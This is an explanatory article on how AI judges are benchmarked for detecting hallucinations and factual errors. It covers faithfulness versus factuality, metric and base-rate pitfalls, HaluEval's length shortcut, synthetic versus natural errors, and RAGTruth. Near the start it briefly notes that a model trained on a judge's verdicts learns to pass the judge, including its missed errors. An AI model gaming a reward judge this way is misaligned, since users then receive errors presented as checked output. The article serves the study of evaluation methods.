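# Benchmarks of factual-error and hallucination detection by AI judges

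## What does an AI judge do when it checks a text for factual errors?

Large language models write fluent text, but some of it is false or unsupported by the documents they were working from. These errors are usually called hallucinations. People can find them by hand, but the work is slow. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) cites machine-written biographies of 110 to 150 words that each contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Developers therefore give much of the checking to other models. An AI judge is any model that returns a verdict on another model's output, and in fact-checking the verdict is whether that output contains a factual error. To test a judge, researchers collect texts whose errors were marked by annotators or planted, run the judge on them, and count how often its verdicts match the known answers. The texts, answer key and scoring rule together form a benchmark.

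Other decisions depend on the judge's verdicts. The company Vectara ranks language models by how often their summaries depart from the source, as measured by its own detection model. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that in Vectara's table of 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. According to *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), rates measured in this way also inform decisions about whether to release a model. Verdicts can also be used to filter texts. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that the machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fake citations. A developer can also use the verdict as a reward in training, so that a model learns to write whatever the judge passes,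 including the errors it misses.

### Checking against the source and against the world

Suppose a museum leaflet reads:

> Apollo 11 lifted off on 16 July 1969. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July while Michael Collins stayed in lunar orbit. The crew splashed down in the Atlantic on 24 July.

The leaflet is fictional, and its last sentence contains a deliberate mistake. The real crew came down in the Pacific. A visitor asks a language model to summarise the leaflet, and the model returns four sentences.

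| Claim in the response | Against the leaflet | Against the world |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11 lifted off in July 1969. | supported | true |
| Armstrong, Aldrin and Collins landed on the Moon four days later. | unsupported | false |
| Armstrong was the first to step onto the surface. | unsupported | true |
| The crew splashed down in the Atlantic. | supported | false |

The middle column is a check of faithfulness, meaning agreement with the source the response was supposed to use, whether or not that source is right. Here the leaflet is the grounding document, and a claim counts as supported only if the leaflet backs all of it. The last column is a check of factuality, meaning agreement with the facts of the world. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which introduces the ranking for a benchmark of eleven human-labelled datasets, calls the first kind of check "grounded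 factuality". This name can confuse newcomers because a claim can pass the check and still be false.

The second claim contains the subtle error. It gives the right mission and date, and all three names appear in the leaflet, but one of them is in the wrong place. A check that only looked for matching words would miss the error.

The third claim is true, and most readers know it, but the leaflet doesn't say so. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) labels a claim unsupported if the document does not entail it, even when the claim is true. The rule is meant for systems that fetch documents and answer from them so that nobody has to rely on a model's memory. If the judge accepts additions because they sound true, users are relying on a model's memory again.

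*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of hallucination benchmarks, distinguishes three relations between a claim and its evidence: supported, contradicted and undetermined. Under this scheme, the leaflet contradicts the claim about Collins and leaves the claim about Armstrong undetermined. Many benchmarks merge the last two into a single label, "unsupported". *MiniCheck* does so on the grounds that outright contradictions are rare in its data.

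The judge usually receives one claim, the text of the document and a short instruction. Do Rosario and Atef publish their instruction in full. Under it, the judge must decide whether the evidence supports every materially important part of the claim. The judge must answer no if any part is missing from the evidence, only partly supported, contradicted, wrong in a number or date, about the wrong entity, or too broad, or if the claim adds a cause or detail. The judge may not use outside knowledge and must reply with a single word, SUPPORTED or NOT_SUPPORTED. For the claim about Collins, a good judge returns only NOT_SUPPORTED, without indicating which name is wrong.

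Small differences in wording can change the task. An early version of that instruction left wrong entities off the list, while the version for a rival model included them. The two researchers fixed this and ran the test again, because swapped names make up a large share of the errors in their data. *JuryProbe* (2026) instead asks its judges whether the claim is "fully consistent with the reference". A judge that takes this question literally would accept the claim about Armstrong, since nothing in the leaflet conflicts with it.

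*JuryProbe* also runs its judges without a reference, which is called closed-book checking. The judge receives only the claim and must answer "true" if it is fully correct and "false" if it contains any error. This setup targets the last column of the table. The claim about Armstrong should now pass and the claim about the Atlantic should fail, provided the judge can recall where Apollo 11 splashed down.

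A judge can mix the two checks, because an instruction to ignore outside knowledge does not remove that knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing the correct reference answers in question-answering data with wrong ones and asking thirteen judges to grade strictly against the reference supplied. On a set of science questions, with each replacement drawn at random from other answers of the same type, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The worst failures were rejections of answers that matched the false reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own belief, so the conflict caused it, not the format of the task.

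The effect varies widely between judges, though. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in the same tests. The open model Qwen-3-30B fell by 49.3 points on the science questions, but a version that reasons before it answers fell by 13.8. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) found very little leakage in a different setting, where models turned structured data into sentences. Its main judge scored faithfulness from 1 to 5, and sentences built on counterfactual data scored 0.049 lower than sentences built on true data. The judges also didn't mark down sentences they took to be counterfactual any more than human annotators did. So a current reasoning model would probably accept the Atlantic claim when told to follow the leaflet, but an older or cheaper judge might not and is worth testing first.

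### Four kinds of judge

The instruction described above suits a frontier judge, which is a large general-purpose language model prompted to check text. The judge needs no special training, and its user can change the task by editing the prompt. But it is expensive, and software has to convert its written answer into a yes or no.

A specialised fact-checker is a smaller model trained mainly to decide whether a document supports a claim. The best of the original MiniCheck models has 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It takes a document and a claim and returns a score between 0 and 1, without giving reasons. A claim that scores above 0.5 counts as supported.

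Decision models, which arrived in 2026, return one of several fixed verdicts with a probability and write no text. The best documented is Jev, from TypeSafe AI. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, describe its three question types: a choice among up to 255 options, a position on a rubric of two to ten levels, and a yes/no question that returns the probability of yes. They pose the grounding check as a yes/no question. Part of the attraction is price, which do Rosario and Atef put at about five cents per thousand claims for Jev and nearly nine dollars for GPT-6 Astra, the frontier judge in their comparison.

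A reward model scores responses so that another model can be trained towards higher scores. The score usually reflects helpfulness, tone and other qualities favoured in the training data, as well as factual accuracy. A reward model may never give a verdict on any particular claim, so it is the hardest of the four to test on a single error.

Across these kinds, some judges return a number and others return one word. Users can make a judge that returns a number stricter by moving the cut-off, but this produces more false alarms (correct or supported claims flagged as errors). They can't adjust a one-word verdict this way unless the provider exposes the probabilities behind the word. Some providers do, but the provider of GPT-6 Astra rejected Do Rosario and Atef's request for them.

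### Why scores from different units do not compare

The table about the leaflet treats each sentence as one claim. A judge could instead give a single verdict on the whole response ("contains an error") or mark the exact words at fault ("and Collins"). It could also split each sentence into atomic facts, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own.

An example from *MiniCheck* shows how a summary's score can depend on whether the judge counts sentences or atomic facts. In a broadcast interview, one speaker predicts that airlines will blame weather and labour problems as beyond their control. Another replies that those are within their control, then concedes the weather but not the labour problems. A language model summarised the exchange in one sentence: some airlines argue that both factors are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The interview supports three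 of the four atomic facts in that sentence. It does not support the fourth, that experts disagree about the weather being beyond the airlines' control, and a judge has to read the second speaker's whole reply to notice. The summary is therefore entirely wrong when counted by sentence but three-quarters right when counted by atomic fact.

The problem gets worse when the judge has to mark the wrong words, or spans, because people do not agree on where an error begins and ends. One person may mark "Collins", another "and Collins", and another the whole clause. Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the answer key marks characters, words, entities or sentences, and on the scoring rule used with each. They also scored human annotators against each other on an English test set of 154 texts. The average human scored 0.288 when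 the key was the stretch that most of the other annotators had marked and only identical boundaries earned credit. The same humans scored 0.653 when overlapping characters earned credit. A detector that scores 0.3 on the first measure may therefore be about as good as a person.

Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks along three axes. One is granularity, the unit of text being checked, which can be a response, a claim, a span, or several of these levels at once.

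Provenance is where the errors came from. In natural data, a model made them while trying to do the task correctly. In semi-natural data, a model also made the errors itself, but researchers provoked them, for instance by withholding the text needed to answer a question. In synthetic data, someone inserted the errors or told a model to insert them. A judge can do well on synthetic errors by recognizing the habits of whoever inserted them, but those habits are absent from the errors that models make on their own.

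A benchmark's typology is the set of labels it uses. Some benchmarks record only whether there is an error, yes or no. Others record how the claim relates to the evidence, for example whether it contradicts the source or adds something with no basis in it. Still others record the kind of error, such as a wrong entity, a wrong circumstance or a muddled reference. With yes/no labels, a judge that catches every contradiction and misses every unsupported addition can get the same score as a judge that does the reverse.

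The survey puts all this into one formula for the score *S* of a detector *d* on a benchmark *B*:

$$S(d;B)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\left[\mu_B(\hat{\ell},\ell)\right],\qquad \hat{\ell}=\Pi_{B\leftarrow d}\big(d(x,y,E)\big)$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the response, *E* the evidence and *ℓ* the correct label. The function Π converts the detector's output into the form the benchmark expects, for example by turning six claim verdicts into one verdict on the response. The metric μ compares the converted verdict with the label, and the score is the average over the benchmark's data, *D*. Provenance determines the data, typology determines the labels, and granularity determines the conversion and often the metric. Only *d* belongs to the detector alone, so we can't conclude from an 80 on one benchmark and a 70 on another that the first detector is better or that the first task is easier.

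### The metrics, and what happens when errors are rare

When a judge is detecting unsupported claims, TP (true positives) is the number of unsupported claims it flags, FN (false negatives) is the number it misses, FP (false positives) is the number of supported claims it flags, and TN (true negatives) is the number of supported claims it accepts.

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

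$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of unsupported claims the judge catches and the share of supported claims it accepts. A judge that guesses at random or accepts every claim scores 50%. F1 combines recall (the share of errors the judge catches) with precision (the share of its flags that are right). It doesn't count true negatives, which are the correct claims the judge leaves unflagged.

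AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to judges that return a number. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of false alarms as the cut-off moves from one extreme to the other. The area under it has a simple reading. If *s* is the judge's suspicion score, *u* a random unsupported claim and *v* a random supported one, then

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(u)>s(v)\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(u)=s(v)\big)$$

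An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Even a judge that ranks perfectly can make bad decisions if the cut-off is poorly chosen. On a small test of spotting malicious instructions in text, Deußer and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.982 for Jev, but at the standard cut-off of 0.5 it caught only half of the attacks.

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. It catches 67% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 11% of the rest, which are roughly the rates Hobbs and Hinson measured for two commercial decision models. The judge therefore flags about 34 of the 50 unsupported claims and about 105 of the 950 supported ones. Its balanced accuracy is a respectable (67 + 89) / 2 = 78%, but a person who reviews the flags will find that only about 24% of them are correct.

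The judge has not become worse at anything. Good claims simply outnumber bad ones nineteen to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate swamps the real catches. The same two rates give very different results as the share of unsupported claims changes:

| Unsupported claims | Flags per 1,000 claims | Flags that are right | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 390 | 86% | 0.75 | 78% |
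| 20% | 222 | 60% | 0.64 | 78% |
| 5% | 138 | 24% | 0.36 | 78% |
| 2% | 121 | 11% | 0.19 | 78% |

F1 also depends on which class the judge is supposed to detect. If that class is "supported", the same judge on the same 1,000 claims (the 5% row) scores 0.93 instead of 0.36. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which class it refers to and how common that class was.

Kim and colleagues asked language models to identify fake references from memory, without a database. GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the fakes but also flagged 41.1% of the genuine references. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the fakes and flagged 5.0% of the genuine references. Both models have a balanced accuracy of 71.3%, but if 2% of references are fake, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct, compared with about 16% of Gemini's. An audit of 4,841 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS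 found fabricated citations in 53 of them, and a paper typically cites dozens of works, so the actual share of fake references may be below 2%.

Collot and colleagues nonetheless argue for balanced accuracy as the main metric, and for their purpose, comparing models by how often they misbehave, the argument is good. If a model's true error rate is *x*, the judge in the worked example will report

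$$y=0.67\,x+0.11\,(1-x)$$

A model with a true error rate of 5% is measured at 13.8%, and one with a true rate of 10% at 16.6%. Both measured rates are much too high, but the models are still in the right order. The gap between them shrinks to 0.56 of its true size, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so a judge with higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the true difference. This assumes that the judge catches errors and raises false alarms at the same rates for both models. If one model's errors are harder to spot, that model will look better than it is.

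For filtering, the judge with lower balanced accuracy can be the better choice. In one of the paper's examples, 8.3% of responses break a rule. Judge A catches 76% of them with a false-alarm rate of 15%, and Judge B catches 57% with a rate of 8%. A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%), but B has the higher F1. Someone who pays staff to read every flag might sensibly pick B, since 41% of its flags are right, compared with 32% of A's. Someone more worried about missing violations than wasting staff time would pick A.

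If a filter blocks any response in which the judge flags at least one claim, its false-alarm rate per response can be much higher than the judge's rate per claim. Suppose a response contains twenty claims, all supported, and the judge wrongly flags 11% of supported claims. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that the response gets through is 0.89 to the power of 20, or about 10%, so the filter would block about nine out of ten such responses.

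## Why are the invented errors in HaluEval easier to detect than real ones?

The catch rates and false-alarm rates in those calculations can vary greatly with the set of errors used to test a detector. HaluEval, a widely used benchmark from 2023, consists mostly of synthetic errors that ChatGPT wrote on request. A small model trained on HaluEval catches more than 99% of its errors, but the same model trained on natural errors misses between 23% and 30% of those. Much of the gap arises because HaluEval's invented answers are far longer than the correct ones, so a detector can pick them out without checking any facts. Frontier judges with no training on the benchmark benefit much less from this difference in length, and one did just as well on a set of natural errors as on HaluEval.

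### How ChatGPT wrote the errors

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) took 10,000 examples from each of three datasets that already contained correct outputs: HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article), OpenDialKG (conversations paired with background facts) and CNN/Daily Mail (news articles with summaries). ChatGPT then wrote a wrong version of each correct output in two steps.

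In the first step, ChatGPT was given the question, a background passage and the right answer, and was told to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The prompt described four ways to go wrong: contradict the passage, misread the question, answer at the wrong level of detail, or draw a conclusion the passage does not allow. One worked example asks which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the invented one is U.S. Highway 70. ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers for every question, one after receiving the whole instruction in a single message and one after receiving it in parts over a conversation.

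In the second step, the researchers filtered ChatGPT's two wrong answers by asking it to choose the correct one. The worked examples in the prompt paired a right answer with a wrong one, but in the real cases both were wrong, so the researchers expected ChatGPT to pick the answer that looked more like the truth. They kept the answer it picked.

The dialogue errors swap one entity for another. In the prompt's example, Steven Spielberg replaces Christopher Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight*. The summary errors contradict the article, make something up, or add a detail that the article does not imply. Errors of the last kind can be very slight. In the prompt's example, an article reports that vets put down a chameleon found at Marl Park, and an animal charity calls it an abandoned and neglected pet. The "hallucinated" summary says the chameleon was found in a Cardiff park and that its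 owners had abandoned and neglected it. The article, as the prompt gives it, only speculates about the owners and never mentions Cardiff, but the "right" summary also places the animal in Cardiff Bay.

HaluEval has a fourth part, which contains natural errors. Li and colleagues took 52,000 general requests, had ChatGPT answer each one three times, and kept the 5,000 requests on which its answers agreed least, because disagreement is often a sign of hallucination. Three annotators from a team of thirty then checked one response to each request. By majority vote, they judged that 977 of the 5,000 responses (19.5%) contained hallucinations.

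In the test, the judge sees one output at a time, chosen at random from the correct and invented versions. It must answer "Yes" if the output contains a hallucination and "No" otherwise. The judge also gets the article when checking a summary, but it gets only the question when checking an answer, so the question-answering part of HaluEval is closed-book. The score is accuracy, and guessing gives about 50% on the three synthetic parts.

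The original scores are now only of historical interest. ChatGPT reached 62.6% on question answering, 72.4% on dialogue and 58.5% on summaries. Anthropic's Claude 2 reached 69.8%, 64.7% and 57.8% on the same tasks, and the original GPT-3 stayed close to 50% on all three. Giving ChatGPT relevant facts from Wikipedia raised its question-answering score to 76.8%. In a side experiment, ChatGPT was also given the correct answer for comparison, and its accuracy fell to 49.2%.

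Scores were higher on the natural part, at 79.4% for ChatGPT and 80.4% for the best model. However, 80.5% of those responses contained no hallucination, so a judge that always answered "No" would have outscored every model tested.

### What length gives away

Friel and Sanyal (*ChainPoll*, 2023) considered using HaluEval to test a detector for their company, Galileo, but rejected it. In the question-answering part, the invented answers averaged 66 characters and the correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers were under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the invented ones.

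These figures are enough to work out how a rule that only counts characters would do. Suppose it flags every answer of 25 characters or more. It catches 95% of the invented answers and accepts 90% of the correct ones:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}(0.95+0.90)=92.5\%$$

With equal numbers of correct and invented answers, plain accuracy is also 92.5%, which is 30 points above ChatGPT's original score on this part and 23 points above Claude 2's.

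The invented answers are longer than the correct ones, which come from HotpotQA and are mostly short phrases, such as "Conservative" for a question about a politician's party. ChatGPT tends to write full sentences. The prompt limited each invented answer to about five words more than the correct one, but five words is a lot to add to a one-word answer. The average gap is 52 characters, which is closer to eight or nine words, so ChatGPT probably exceeded the limit. The filter couldn't fix this because both of its candidates came from ChatGPT. Friel and Sanyal describe the correct answers as ordinary ChatGPT output too, but according to Li and colleagues they come from the original datasets. A detector can therefore score well by learning to tell ChatGPT's writing from HotpotQA's.

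Different authorship can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) measured 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about US company filings. Llama 3.3 70B wrote both the faithful and the hallucinated answers, yet the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer was shorter than 28 words, while the median faithful answer had 25. Flagging every answer of 28 words or more would therefore catch every hallucination and accept at least half of the faithful answers, for a balanced accuracy of at least 75%. Asking a model to hallucinate seems to make it write longer answers.

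Natural errors also tend to be longer, but the difference is much smaller. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered three sets of factual questions, and GPT-4o mini marked the answers. Ranking the answers by length alone gave an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, a well-known method that samples ten answers and measures how far their meanings diverge, reached 0.77 and 0.73. On HaluEval, the 25-character rule alone corresponds to an AUROC of 0.925.

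Some of the length signal in that experiment may come from refusals, because the marking scheme treats "I don't know" as a hallucination and a polite refusal is usually longer than a two-word answer. But if any of the signal comes from real errors, a benchmark that matched lengths exactly would remove a cue that a detector could legitimately use. Length is a problem in HaluEval because it is such a strong cue that a detector needs little else.

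Friel and Sanyal built a benchmark from answers that ChatGPT gave without being asked to make errors. Their detector asks GPT-3.5 for a verdict five times and uses the share of "yes" votes as its score. It had the highest average AUROC of the methods they compared, at 0.78.

### Trained detectors and prompted judges

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested the same detectors on HaluEval's question-answering part and on sets of natural errors, including RAGTruth and its own TRIVIA+. For the natural sets, people marked errors in answers that models had written from source documents. The detectors also received the source passage, which was not provided in the original HaluEval test.

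A Mistral 7B detector, fine-tuned separately on examples from each dataset, had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a carefully written prompt and no fine-tuning, scored 0.825, 0.617 and 0.694 respectively. Adding three worked examples to Claude's prompt changed its scores by about 0.01 at most.

On these numbers both detectors do much worse on natural errors. But F1 also falls when errors are rarer. Half of the HaluEval answers contain an error. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that the share is about 35% in the TRIVIA+ test data and only about 18% in RAGTruth. To remove this effect, take the share of errors caught, *t*, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, and work out what F1 would be if half of the answers were wrong:

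$$F_1^{50\%}=\frac{2t}{1+t+f}$$

On RAGTruth, Claude catches 85.6% of the errors and wrongly flags about 20.6% of the good answers, which gives 1.712 / 2.062 = 0.83.

| Test data | Answers with errors | Fine-tuned 7B model, F1 | The same at 50% errors | Prompted judge, F1 | The same at 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| RAGTruth | about 18% | 0.671 | 0.78 | 0.617 | 0.83 |
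| TRIVIA+ | about 35% | 0.663 | 0.75 | 0.694 | 0.78 |

The prompted judge's drop on RAGTruth disappears. Its balanced accuracy also shows no drop there, at 81.5% on HaluEval and 82.5% on RAGTruth. It was lower on TRIVIA+, at 76.6%, and on Dolly, a much smaller set of natural errors, at 69.2%. So this judge finds natural errors harder to detect than HaluEval's invented ones in some datasets but not in others.

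After the adjustment, the fine-tuned model's AUROC falls from 0.999 on HaluEval to 0.871 on RAGTruth and 0.777 on TRIVIA+. This drop would be expected if the model had learned HaluEval's shortcuts during training. Chen and colleagues also plotted the answers from each dataset using a language model that places similar texts close together. HaluEval's invented answers formed a separate region, while the natural errors were mixed in with the correct answers.

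The drop may have other causes. The model had less to learn from in TRIVIA+, which has 3,224 examples in total, against HaluEval's 20,000. TRIVIA+ passages are also longer, with a median of about 2,800 characters against 321 in HaluEval, but length can't account for most of the difference. On TRIVIA+ examples with passages under 1,000 characters, where 40% of answers contain errors, the fine-tuned model's F1 was still only 0.725. The true drop may be somewhat larger, because the researchers chose the model's cut-off on the test data, which inflates its scores and can inflate them more where the classes overlap.

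HaluEval can also rank detectors in the wrong order. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they contradict the answer being tested. In this comparison, it had an AUROC of 0.91 on HaluEval, well above the prompted judge's 0.815. On RAGTruth, its AUROC fell to 0.58, barely better than guessing, while the judge scored 0.825.

### Detectors that read a model's internal states

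*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) argues more broadly that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from how the benchmarks are built. It compares 22 methods on six datasets, using Llama 3.3 70B as the main model. Most of these methods look for signs of hallucination in the model's internal states, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. None is a frontier judge that reads a claim and its source and returns a verdict, so the results provide little evidence about prompted judges.

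Their main control is a baseline that uses no language model at all. It compares the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference answer, giving rare words more weight:

$$s=\cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\,\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here *r*<sub>hal</sub> is the hallucinated answer, *r*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference answer, and tfidf turns a text into a list of weighted word counts. This baseline reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, but its high score is unsurprising because it has access to the reference answer, which a judge does not have. The 25-character rule is better evidence of a shortcut because it uses only the answer being tested.

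In the standard HaluEval test, as Li and colleagues describe it, the judge is given one answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the high scores to HaluEval putting the correct and the hallucinated answer in the same prompt, which does not match that description.

A second experiment in *PARALLAX* is more persuasive. It tested the paper's own detector, DRIFT, a simple classifier trained on how a network's internal states change between layers. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but 0.62 when Llama answered HaluEval questions freely. Both tests used questions from the same benchmark, so the different source of the answers is the most likely cause of the drop.

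Most methods performed close to chance on the other datasets too. On RAGTruth, all but one had an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.57. The exception, which measures how much the internal states vary across ten sampled answers, reached 0.78. The paper's text, however, gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all the methods. DRIFT and an older trained classifier called SAPLMA did much better on HaluBench, a question-answering set from Patronus AI, with 0.91 each. But the text baseline reached 0.77 there, so wording may explain part of their success.

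Shortcuts cannot explain all of these results, because most of the older methods were near chance on HaluEval too, even with the cue available. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.43 on HaluEval in this study, compared with 0.91 in the one by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues. The two teams used different models to produce the extra samples, which may or may not explain such a large gap. Until someone explains the gap, the general finding that many of these detectors are weak is safer to rely on than any single score.

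### The case for synthetic errors

Natural errors take a lot of human work to collect. In HaluEval's natural part, three people read each of the 5,000 responses and found only 977 examples of hallucination, even though the researchers had picked the requests most likely to produce hallucinations. ChatGPT wrote the other 30,000 errors without annotators. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that natural errors occur unpredictably and differ from model to model. With synthetic errors, researchers know which words they changed and can decide how obvious to make the change. Developers also use synthetic errors for training, as the MiniCheck team did.

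The labels are less certain than this suggests, because a model told to make a mistake sometimes fails to make one. Chen, Zhu and Wang asked a model for hallucinations in nine categories and then ran a separate check on each answer. Every attempt worked in the easiest category, 79% worked when the model had to swap in a wrong entity, and 66% worked in the hardest category. Without the check, every failed attempt would have gone into the data as a hallucination. HaluEval's filter compares two supposedly wrong answers with each other but doesn't check whether either is wrong, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the generated data still needs quality control.

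Better construction can also weaken the shortcuts. In PHANTOM, the median share of three-word sequences that also appear in the source is 0.545 for faithful answers and 0.338 for hallucinated ones, a gap of about 0.21. Chen, Zhu and Wang made their new hallucinations mostly by editing correct answers, and the gap between the mean shares was only 0.05. The comparison is slightly inexact because the first gap is between medians and the second between means, but a smaller gap makes sense because an edited answer keeps most of the original wording.

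Qiu and colleagues use the same approach on a larger scale in HaluCheck, a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs in English and Chinese. They first looked at where language models make errors on their own, and found high error rates for numbers, dates, people and man-made objects. Based on this, they made three kinds of change to Wikipedia passages and question-answering data: attaching a fact to the wrong entity, altering a number, and inventing a detail. Each change is obvious, moderate or subtle. Models from several families write the changes and other models score the results, so that the whole set doesn't share one model's patterns. The researchers also checked samples by hand. The two versions of a passage should be similar in length, except perhaps where the change adds a detail. The smaller test set never contains both versions of the same passage.

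Judges can answer "hallucinated", "non-hallucinated" or "uncertain". An "uncertain" answer earns half a point, so a judge that always gives it scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models on the altered real-world passages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with about 84%, and most of the others, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored between 50% and 70%. Almost all the models were worse at locating or correcting the wrong words than at detecting that something was wrong.

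Another part of HaluCheck plants errors in records of AI agents at work, for example by having the agent misreport what a tool returned. The best score on this part was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. These figures and the ones for altered passages show that synthetic errors are not always easy to detect. A trained detector can easily spot HaluEval's question-answering errors because of how ChatGPT wrote them and what the researchers paired them with.

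Models trained on even a carefully constructed dataset may not generalise beyond it. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models on HaluCheck, the models got better at recognising particular patterns of hallucination but did not reliably improve on data from other sources.

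## How well do judges catch errors that models make on their own when given sources?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for documents relevant to a request and adds them to the model's prompt. The model is supposed to answer from those documents, but it still gets some details wrong or adds things that the documents don't contain.

On RAGTruth, a widely used collection of such errors, the three best judges in a late-2026 comparison each had a balanced accuracy of about 83%. A small model from 2023 did about as well after training on RAGTruth's own examples. The three newer judges make very different mistakes, though, and some of their apparent false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed.

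### Turning ordinary responses into a benchmark

Benchmarks of natural errors rely on people to find the mistakes that models make on their own. Researchers collect ordinary responses and show annotators the documents that the model had. The annotators mark the exact words that the documents don't support, or label each sentence. Most benchmarks also reduce these marks to one label per response, and they label a response a hallucination if it contains even one unsupported detail.

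Chen and colleagues give an example from their benchmark, TRIVIA+. A passage dates the Battle of Gettysburg to 1–3 July 1863 and mentions that it had the most casualties of the war. The second sentence of a model's three-sentence answer puts the casualties at over 50,000, a number that isn't in the passage. The other two sentences are fine, but the whole answer counts as unfaithful. A judge that flags the answer gets full credit, even if it objected to one of the other two sentences.

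### RAGTruth

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected 17,790 responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model answered 989 everyday questions from the web-search dataset MS MARCO, with three retrieved passages per question. Each also wrote overviews of 1,033 restaurants and nightlife venues from Yelp records and customer reviews, and summarised 943 news articles.

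Two annotators marked each response independently, and responses on which they differed considerably got a third review. The two agreed on whether there was an error in 91.8% of responses, and on which words were wrong in 78.8%. They found 14,289 faulty spans in 7,664 responses (43.1% of all responses).

Annotators labeled each span as either a conflict with the source or a baseless addition, and as either evident or subtle. One passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's answer recommends 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". The annotators called this an evident conflict, although a reader in a hurry could easily miss it. Baseless additions were much more common than conflicts, especially in answers to questions.

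Two of the labelling rules affect what a judge has to flag. True information counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't contain it, though an extra tag lets users exclude these cases. It is also a hallucination to treat a blank field in a Yelp record as a "no", such as writing that a business has no Wi-Fi when the Wi-Fi field is blank. Mistakes of this second kind help explain why 68.6% of the business overviews contain an error, compared with about 30% of the answers and summaries.

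Niu and colleagues set aside 450 inputs, with six responses each, to test detectors. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on the remaining data, and it reached an F1 of 0.787. GPT-4 Turbo, with only a prompt, reached 0.634. It caught 97.9% of the bad responses, but fewer than half of its flags were right. On the business overviews, it caught every error with a precision of 64.3%, about what a judge would get by flagging every overview.

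A judge that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of responses with errors, *π*. Its F1 is therefore

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

About 35% of the test responses contain an error, so flagging everything would score 0.52. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.529.

Both kinds of detector had more trouble finding the exact words that were wrong. The fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.527 and GPT-4 Turbo had 0.283, based on overlapping characters.

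The fine-tuned detector was still useful for choosing between responses. Niu and colleagues took one response from Llama 2 7B and one from Mistral 7B for each test input. Choosing at random gave a response with a hallucination 52.4% of the time. Choosing the one with fewer flagged spans reduced this to 41.1%. Accepting only responses with no flagged spans reduced it to 19.3%, but left 122 of the 450 inputs without a response.

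### What later judges score on RAGTruth

Prompted judges soon raised fewer false alarms. On the question-answering part, 33% of GPT-4 Turbo's flags were right, compared with 48% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the later test by Chen and colleagues. Claude caught slightly fewer of the errors, at 86% compared with 91%.

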